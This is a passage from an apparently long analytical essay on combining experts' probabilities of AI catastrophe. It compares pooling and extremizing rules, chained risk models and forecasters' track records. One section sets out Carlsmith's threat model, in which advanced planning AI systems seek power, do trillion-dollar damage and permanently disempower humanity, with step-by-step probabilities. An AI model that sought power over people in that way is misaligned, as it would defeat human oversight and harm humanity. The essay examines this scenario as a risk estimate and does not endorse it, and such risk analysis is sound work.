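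A linear pool gives the same result whether the types are merged before or after pooling, which statisticians call the marginalization property. Medians also lack this property. If three experts divide their probability among three outcomes as 50-25-25, 25-50-25 and 25-25-50, the medians are 25% each and add up to 75%.

Another advantage of the logarithmic pool is that, when experts agree on how strong a piece of new evidence is, it gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose a warning sign appears that all five experts think is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert multiplies their odds by ten, so their answers become about 1%, 9%, 34%, 71% and 91%. The logarithmic pool of these new answers is 30%, and updating the old pool of 4.0% also gives 30%. With the mean, the order matters, since pooling the new answers gives 41%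 but updating the old mean of 15.2% gives 64%.

A rule whose result does not depend on this order is externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only logarithmic pools qualify. (For a single yes-or-no event, the median of an odd number of experts also passes this test, because updating does not change their order.)

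No ordinary pool has both properties. If merging outcomes doesn't change the result, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B, whatever the experts say about each. Only a weighted mean meets this condition when there are at least three outcomes and the rule keeps any opinion that all the experts share.

Updating a weighted mean changes the experts' weights, because it favours those who thought the evidence more likely. The expert who gave the catastrophe 50% expected the warning sign most, so updating the mean raises that expert's weight from 20% to 46%. Updating each expert's answer first and then pooling keeps the weight at 20%. The two methods can agree for every possible piece of evidence only if one expert has all the weight. Koliander and colleagues prove this for continuous quantities. Genest called a similar result, in which the consensus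 ignores all opinions but one, "generally unacceptable".

Such a dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve properties that Koliander and colleagues list, so a rule can have many attractive properties and still be useless. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a deeper objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argue that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

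Requiring consistency when outcomes are merged can also waste information. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two political scientists whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them thinks Nixon is probably an extraterrestrial, the man should also ignore that person's answer about residence. A rule that uses only the answers about residence cannot do this. Likewise, an AI expert's answers to other questions may be good evidence of how far to trust their estimate of catastrophe.

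### Whether fat tails survive

The same rules can combine whole distributions. A linear pool averages the experts' density curves, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as the usual choice for this purpose. A logarithmic pool multiplies the curves, after raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result:

linear: f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

logarithmic: f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ.

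Suppose one expert believes that a quantity follows a standard normal distribution. Another believes in a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a tail index of 1. The chance of exceeding 10 is practically zero for the first expert and 3.2% for the second. An equally weighted linear pool gives 1.6%. The logarithmic pool has a density proportional to

e^(−x²/4) / √(1+x²),

and its chance of exceeding 10 is about one in ten trillion. The tail becomes thin for any positive weight on the normal distribution, although with a small weight this happens further out.

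If all the experts' distributions have power-law tails, the logarithmic pool also has a fat tail, and its index is the weighted average of theirs. The linear pool has the lowest of the experts' indices. With equal weights and indices of 1 and 3, the logarithmic pool has an index of 2 and a finite mean, while the linear pool has an index of 1 and an infinite mean. If the pool is instead the median of the experts' probabilities at each threshold, and the number of experts is odd, the combined tail is fat only if most of the experts' tails are.

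Koliander and colleagues show that the linear and logarithmic pools each minimise an average divergence from the experts' distributions, but with divergence measured in opposite directions. The penalty for the linear pool is severe if the pooled distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that an expert thinks possible, while the penalty for the logarithmic pool is severe if it gives weight to an outcome that an expert almost rules out. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether to trust the expert who takes an extreme outcome seriously or the one who dismisses it.

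Weitzman (2013), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, applied linear averaging to real experts. In an earlier study, 14 climate scientists had each named the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide that they thought had a 25% chance of being exceeded, and the warming with a 5% chance. The gap between the two shows how fast each scientist's tail falls, and it ranged from 0.6°C to 4°C. Weitzman assumed that every scientist's tail was exponential above 4.5°C, with a rate θ, and fitted a gamma distribution to the spread of θ among scientists. Averaging the exponential tails over this distribution gives

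P(X > x | X > 4.5) = [1 + 0.198(x − 4.5)]^(−5.5).

This is a fat tail with an index of about 5.5, although every tail combined to produce it is thin. Weitzman compared it with a single exponential with the average rate.

| Warming above | Single exponential with the average rate | Average of the scientists' exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 19% | 23% |
| 10°C | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 12°C | 0.03% | 0.66% |

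These are probabilities given that warming exceeds 4.5°C. A logarithmic pool of exponential curves is an exponential with the average rate, so Weitzman's table also compares the two pools. They give nearly the same probability at 6°C but differ by a factor of about 20 at 12°C.

Weitzman calls the calculation extremely crude. Averaging the 14 fitted exponentials directly, without the gamma distribution, gives 1.8% for 10°C, and nearly three quarters of that comes from two of the scientists. The large increase at 10°C therefore comes from the scientists' answers. At high enough temperatures, this direct average falls exponentially, at the rate of the scientist whose tail falls most slowly. The fat tail beyond 10°C is an extrapolation, because the power law arises from the gamma distribution's allowance for other scientists whose tails fall more slowly than any in the sample.

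Linear and logarithmic pools could differ even more for forecasts of economic growth. In a linear pool, a 1% weight on Roodman's model is enough for it to account for most of the probability of explosive growth. A logarithmic pool of that model and a normal distribution for growth would nearly eliminate that probability.

### Reasons for extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a combined forecast may be too close to 50%. Random errors distort a mean near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert's estimate can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so the mean tends to fall below 99%. Such errors do not distort a median.

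Missing information affects medians as well. Suppose each forecaster says 60% because they have one piece of evidence for an event and know they lack others. If their pieces are all different, someone who saw them all could be much more confident than 60%. Each forecaster is right to be cautious, but the median forecast is still 60%, which underuses what the group knows.

How far to extremize depends on how much of their evidence the experts share. Let L̄ be the experts' average log-odds and L₀ the log-odds of their shared starting point, the probability they would all give before seeing any separate evidence. The combined log-odds are then

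L₀ + a(L̄ − L₀).

If all the experts have the same evidence, a is 1. If their evidence is entirely independent, a equals the number of experts. Koliander and colleagues call the rule for this second case multiplicative pooling. The usual form of extremizing assumes a starting point of 50%, where L₀ is zero.

The post on LessWrong gives an example in which two experts each estimate 25% from independent evidence. If they both started from 50%, each found evidence favouring "no" by 3 to 1, and the correct combined estimate is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence favouring "yes" by 3 to 1, and the combined estimate should be 50%. If they had instead both read the same report, the combined estimate should be 25%.

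### Tests on questions with known answers

Baron and colleagues tested extremizing in a forecasting tournament on international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The tournament had 1,973 forecasters in its first year, and the test used 80 questions with two possible outcomes. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower scores are better.

| Forecasters and rule | Best factor a | Brier score without extremizing | Brier score with it |
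|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. Means needed more extremizing than medians, and forecasts from self-rated experts, who presumably had more information, needed less than other people's. But the team fitted each factor to the same questions used to score it, which exaggerates the benefit of extremizing. They also mention later data in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

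A companion paper, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), extremized the average of the log-odds. This method beat several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 forecasters. The two papers share most of their authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

A larger test used 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the online forecasting platform Metaculus and gave more weight to recent forecasts. The rules' scores are shown below. The log score is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, and lower is again better.

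| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized by 1.55 from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| The same, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The last row starts from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known exactly in advance. The factor of 1.55 is also the one that worked best on these questions. On a similar set of 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 gave a worse log score than no extremizing (0.386 against 0.370).

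Giving extra weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's Brier score more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did. Without that weighting, the mean scored 0.138 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. The gap between the two rules was smaller on 330 later questions, at 0.094 against 0.090.

The scoring rule can favour one pool over another. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches each scoring rule with a pool that guarantees the largest possible advantage over the experts' average score, whichever outcome occurs. This is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the log score. On the Metaculus questions the logarithmic pool did better on both scores, so the choice of score does not fully explain its success.

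### Applying the results to rare catastrophes

These tests provide little evidence about probabilities near 1%, because distinguishing 4% from 0.9% requires many resolved questions. Among 100 questions of the same kind, the chance that none of the events happens is about 2% if the true rate is 4%, and about 40% if it is 0.9%.

The choice of starting point causes a larger problem. Extremizing from 50% always lowers a small probability, but an expert on AI catastrophe may have started much lower. Before considering the evidence about AI, someone might have given a new technology a 1% or 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Extremizing the five-person panel's 4.0% from either of those starting points, by the same factor of 1.5, raises it.

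| Assumed starting point | Estimate after extremizing by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 21% |

If the evidence were entirely independent, the factor would be 5. The estimate would then be about one in 7.5 million from a starting point of 50%, and 93% from a starting point of 1%. No study of AI experts has established either the starting point or the overlap in their evidence, so extremizing cannot show whether their combined estimate is too high or too low.

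Some theorists avoid guessing how much the experts' evidence overlaps by choosing the rule that does best in the worst case. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky applied this approach to probability forecasts in 2018 and judged each rule by how far it can fall short of someone who knows what evidence each expert has. Later work on estimates of quantities assumed that each additional expert adds less information than the one before, and found that the best factor for a large panel is about 1.73, again measured from a shared starting point. The proof does not cover applying that factor to log-odds, and the starting point is still unknown.

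AI experts' combined estimates may also need little extremizing. Most of the arguments about catastrophe are public, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration remained far apart after discussing them. Experts who disagree despite having the same evidence are probably judging it differently, so combining their estimates does not add evidence that would justify more confidence. The problem is then closer to choosing between models when only one is right, which favours the mean. Taking the mean, however, assumes that every expert's view is equally likely to be right, and a panel's membership is a weak basis for that assumption.

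### Weighting by performance and letting experts revise

Unequal weights can change the estimate more than the choice of rule does. Removing the expert who said 50% lowers the panel's mean from 15.2% to 6.5%, while removing the one who said 0.1% raises it to 19%.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their performance. Experts first answer test questions about quantities whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true value in twenty should fall below the 5% quantile and about one in twenty above the 95% quantile. Cooke's method scores how well each expert's results match this pattern, multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. A linear pool then combines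 the experts' distributions using these weights.

Good weights require a lot of data. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish rules that anyone can apply at once, such as simple averaging, from weighted averages, which need records of past performance. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the "forecast combination puzzle", in which weights estimated from past results are often so noisy that a simple average does better. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, concluded from a large literature that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

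For AI catastrophe, researchers could write test questions about benchmark scores or investment, but not about past catastrophes. An expert who predicts AI capabilities well may still judge badly whether those capabilities would kill people. Performance weights based on the test questions would then give that expert's estimate of catastrophe risk too much influence.

In the Delphi method, experts revise their answers before anyone calculates an average, and the effect depends partly on how they compromise. Suppose the five panel members learn nothing new, but each moves halfway towards the group average. If the move is measured in log-odds, the geometric mean of odds stays at 4.0%, but the mean probability falls from 15.2% to 6.7%. If it is measured in probability, the mean stays at 15.2% and the geometric mean of odds rises to 13.3%.

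Revising estimates is more useful when participants exchange reasons and evidence as well as numbers. If they share this information successfully, each person's estimate reflects what the others know, which removes the main reason for extremizing. Researchers who extremize after a Delphi process therefore risk counting the same evidence twice.

### The rules behind published AI estimates

The main estimates of AI risk use several different rules.

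| Study and event | Rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI catastrophe by 2100 | median of each group | 12% (experts), 2.1% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts survey, extinction or permanent disempowerment | median | 5% |
| LEAP, AI catastrophe by 2050 | median | 2% |
| AIRO, AI catastrophe by 2050 | median of four AI models | 6% |
| MIT FutureTech's Delphi study, catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years | mean after revision | 21.5% |
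| Samotsvety, over a million deaths in one of the next ten years | geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |

A median suits a large survey because a few careless answers of 0% or 100% barely affect it, but it also hides a worried minority. If two of the five experts had said 90%, the median would still have been 5%, although the mean would have been 37%. For questions about quantities, LEAP's researchers instead averaged the experts' distributions (a linear pool), which keeps any fat tails that the fitted curves allow.

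The Delphi study's means count high answers in full, so its estimate would probably be lower if it used medians.

Samotsvety published its forecasters' individual answers in 2024, so anyone can apply the other rules to them. Six forecasters gave AI a 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35% chance of causing more than a million deaths in one of the next ten years. The mean of these answers is 17.3% and the median is 13%. Extremizing the group's 9.7% by a factor of 1.5, with 50% as the starting point, would give 3.4%.

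The group says it used a model where a good one existed, as for asteroids, and the geometric mean of odds where a risk required more subjective judgement. It does not say why it preferred that mean to others. Its estimate for an alien invasion shows how much the choice of mean can matter when forecasters disagree about a very unlikely event. Three people gave 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%, and the group reported 0.00014%. The ordinary mean of their answers is 0.033%, about 250 times as high.

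## Risk models built from estimates of each step

A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into steps and estimate them one at a time. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the product is the probability of the whole chain:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps),

where the vertical bar means "given". This equation holds for any events, so errors can come only from the estimates themselves or from routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. The method's main attraction is that two people who disagree about the total can see which step they disagree about.

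### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power is useful for almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goals might try to take it from people.

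| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
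| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%, but his note announcing this gives no new figures for the steps. Small changes would be enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh (from 65% to 74%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the product to 10%.

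Carlsmith warns of several ways such a calculation can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a chain of six practically certain steps a probability of at most 53%, and a chain of twelve at most 28%. Using fewer steps can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong.

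Catastrophe could also happen without every step. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios. But the product is a lower bound only if the step estimates are right, and Carlsmith calls them "unstable" and "subjective".

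### Why a product of uncertain steps is skewed

Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, and a forecaster thinks each one's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for an average of 50%. The risk of catastrophe depends on how many of the six steps have a 90% probability.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
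|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 1.6% | 53% | 0.83 |
| five | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.55 |
| four | 23% | 0.66% | 0.15 |
| three or fewer | 66% | 0.07% or less | 0.02 |

The mean risk is 1.6%, the same as if each of the six steps had a probability of exactly 50%. The median is only 0.07%. A single low value makes the whole product small, and high values at other steps can't make up for it because no probability can exceed 100%. More than half of the mean comes from the one case in 64 where every step is likely.

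### Froolow's 1.6%

A health economist who writes under the name Froolow applied this reasoning to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if AI with general human-level abilities is invented. The funder had said that moving its estimate below 3% would be a major change.

Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations in a galaxy that ought to contain many. Earlier researchers had multiplied single best guesses for factors such as the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord instead sampled each factor from the range of published estimates, and found that an empty galaxy was not surprising. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the result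 with a coin toss. If heads means 10 billion alien civilisations and tails means none, the average is 5 billion, but the chance of seeing none is still 50%.

To get a range of estimates for AI, Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that general human-level AI had been invented, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic. The averages for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

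Froolow then drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow used the geometric mean of their odds, 1.6%, as the headline estimate, but put more weight on the claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

### Whether the low median lowers the risk

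Readers objected that nobody should bet at 1.6%, because the right figure for a single bet is the mean of the simulated probabilities. That mean was 9.65%. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, as in Froolow's results, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, more than the whole 1.6%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an interactive model published in 2023, explains why the method works for estimating whether alien civilisations exist but not for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one. That probability depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, which increases with uncertainty about the factors. The probability of a catastrophe is instead the mean of the distribution. If the steps are independent, this is the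 product of the mean estimates for each step, however uncertain those estimates are. Making each of Carlsmith's estimates more uncertain lowered the model's median from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean.

They also point out that the direction of the effect depends on how the modeller sets up the chain. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if it solves six problems, and its chance of solving each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The mean risk is then 98.4% and the median is 99.9%, so uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. The change is an illusion in both cases, because the mean is the same as if each problem had exactly a 50% chance.

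The choice of average explains most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, though Froolow replied that this choice was secondary and that the point of the essay was the distribution. The 18.7% came from averaging the answers to each step as odds, which gives a higher result than a plain mean when most answers are near the top of the scale. Multiplying the plain means gives 9.7%, almost exactly the mean of the simulations. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the simulations with a geometric mean. The 1.6% figure also depends on a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step.

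### The value of finding out

Froolow also claims that the spread matters for decisions even if the mean doesn't change. A funder might prepare very differently for a risk of 1% than for one of 50%, so learning which is closer to the truth would be valuable.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a precaution halves the risk of catastrophe but has drawbacks as bad as a 3-point risk of catastrophe. If the risk is known to be 10%, the precaution removes 5 points of risk, for a net gain of 2 points. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 46%. The mean is still 10%, and taking the precaution without knowing which risk is real still gains 2 points on average. Someone who could find out first would take the precaution only if the risk were 46%. That would gain 20 points one time in five, or 4 on average, so the knowledge is worth 2 points.

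This works only if researchers can tell the two cases apart before it is too late, and Froolow's simulations can't show whether they can. One respondent might think survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which nobody can predict. Another might think controlling AI is equally likely to turn out easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50%, even though research could be very valuable if the second is right and useless if the first is. The spread in the simulations reflects differences between respondents, not how many possible worlds are safe, so it doesn't follow that we probably live in a low-risk world.

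The survey is more useful as a guide to where people disagree. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that an AI able to do a lot of damage would disempower humanity, against 57% for all respondents. Froolow thought this step accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' totals, but using the experts' figure for that step when multiplying all respondents' estimates raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the way to the experts' 29.6%. Whether people could contain such an AI is still the largest single disagreement, and Froolow recommended studying it first.

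### Steps that are likely or unlikely together

The mean is safe from the effects of uncertainty only when the steps' probabilities are independent. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y,

and the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together. AI risk could easily work this way. If AI systems turn out to be very hard to understand, for example, companies would be more likely to deploy a dangerous one by mistake and people would find it harder to stop.

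The same six steps, each with a probability of 10% or 90%, could instead depend on one unknown fact that makes them all 10% or all 90%. The risk would then be 53% in half of the possible worlds and one in a million in the other half. The mean would be 27%, which is 17 times the figure for independent steps, although the uncertainty about each individual step is unchanged.

This example also shows the error people make when they estimate a later step without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Once the first step occurs, the world in which every step has a 90% chance becomes nine times as likely as the other world. The second step should then get 82%, and a forecaster who gives it 50% has not updated on the first. Carlsmith's method allows for this update because each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, but the forecaster still has to make it.

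Froolow's sampling removes any connection between an expert's answers on different steps. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers produces imaginary experts who are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

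In reply to this criticism, Froolow found few strong correlations between the survey answers and judged it reasonable to treat them as independent. But multiplying each respondent's own six answers before averaging gave a much higher mean than shuffling answers between respondents did.

| How the survey answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled between respondents, then multiplied | 9.65% | 1.6% |
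| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Respondents' direct estimates of the total | – | 23.2% |

Correlations that look weak for any pair of steps therefore nearly doubled the mean. Whether to keep them depends on their cause, which a survey can't show. Shuffling loses information if the correlations reflect real links between the steps, but if they come only from some people being gloomy about everything, it may cancel part of that error.

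The discrepancy is larger in the last column, where respondents' direct estimates of the total were about ten times as high as their estimates for the individual steps implied. Either they gave the steps probabilities that were too low, as Carlsmith feared people would, or they had not realised how quickly the combined probability falls as steps are added, even when each step is likely. Some may also have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

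The 2023 interactive model also treats the steps as independent. It uses estimates from experts whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report, and lists the reviewers' median as 9.15%. The model fits a curve to the answers for each step and samples from the curves separately, which implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' actual median. The builders acknowledge that the real covariances are probably not zero. Their model makes it easy for people to compare assumptions, and they report that a similar approach led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on what to do with old oil platforms off California. That is evidence that such models can settle arguments, but not that their probabilities are accurate.

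### Models of nearer risks

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry have long modeled risk as chains of steps, using expert estimates and simulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply these methods to AI. One is a probabilistic risk assessment framework by Wisakanto and others (2025). Its users look systematically for hazards and trace how each could lead to harm. They then multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They put each estimate in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. This avoids false precision but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If each band covers a factor of ten, the product of three can be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

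Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, say that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to test risk models properly. Their own method starts with cyberattacks, where records are better. For each type of attack, it calculates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious code. The team first estimates every factor without AI, using historical rates and incident reports, and has a specialist review the figures. Experts then estimate most of the factors again for an AI that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty, which links the risk to test results that developers already publish. Because the factors are multiplied, expected damage would rise eightfold if AI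 doubled the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes and their chance of success. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

The simulation avoids Froolow's shuffling problem by drawing all the factors in each run from the same expert. If one expert is pessimistic throughout, the results keep that pattern. The model still omits some links between factors, such as a higher chance of success attracting more attackers. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.25% or 0.75%. If the higher values always occur together, expected damage is 25% higher than if the two factors are independent.

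Murray and colleagues also say that the method probably underestimates risks with fat tails. Experts give a best guess and a range for the average damage, not for the worst attack, so the simulation can miss rare attacks that cause far more damage than usual. They recommend modelling these attacks separately. This limits the method's usefulness for estimating the risk of global catastrophe, where the tail is the main concern.

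So far, the validation has mostly checked the process. In one test, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This shows a specialist can notice a badly wrong step, but one review can't establish that the other nine probabilities were right. As a stronger test, the team proposes publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

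### Language models as expert panels

Filling in one of these risk models can take human experts up to a month of part-time work. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models. Five copies of a language model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. They follow the Delphi method, and another copy summarises their answers between rounds.

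Nobody can observe the true probability of most steps, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on a quantity they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked a panel to predict it from the rates of other agents. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation almost disappeared or turned negative, so the panels were using what they knew about the agents.

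They were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In a chain of six steps with independent ranges, the chance that every range contains the true value is 26% if each does so 80% of the time, and about 0.4% if each does so 39% of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts with language models, and the models agreed less with people on questions that required more extrapolation from known facts. In a study of how much AI would help people write malware, two human panels differed by 17 points on average, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. The models also matched people fairly well on the probability of steps in a ransomware attack, but less well on the number of attackers and attempts. On sea-level rise, the absolute gap between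 the models and people was largest for the most distant dates, but even for 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about half the human median.

The estimates of five simulated specialists are also not independent. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model ended up only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel run on one model is therefore effectively a single source, and the agreement among its members can make its estimate look very certain.

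Even if the estimates in Carlsmith's chain were as accurate as the panels' estimates for cybersecurity tasks, the range for the total would be wide. The correct total would be 3.0% if all six estimates were 5 percentage points too high, and 8.4% if all six were 5 points too low. There is little reason to expect errors that small for a step such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, since no panel has seen the outcome of a similar case.

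## Track records: how accurate such forecasters have been

Many of the people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe have also answered questions whose outcomes are now known. On questions about AI, they mostly underestimated the pace of progress. So far, though, their accuracy does little to show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, some with short deadlines so that the organisers could test whether people who predict the near future well hold different views about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025).

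Three of the questions were about AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

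| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The rapid improvement of language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A typical one favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Combining all four as if they were independent would give about 65 to 1.

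Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. On carbon capture, forecasters expected too much change rather than too little. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

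Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that predicts no change would also be right about extinction every year until it happened, so its success is not evidence that the risk is low.

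The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. However, the accuracy scores came from only 38 questions, so luck had a large effect on them and could have hidden a real relationship. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster gets the better score 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% over 400. By the same calculation, this would happen about 27% of the time over 38 questions.

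### Forecasts since 2025

LEAP's panellists have made similar mistakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four best earlier models together had solved three. The advance was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% about five years before the median expert expected.

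In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares other LEAP forecasts, including some he made as a panellist, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
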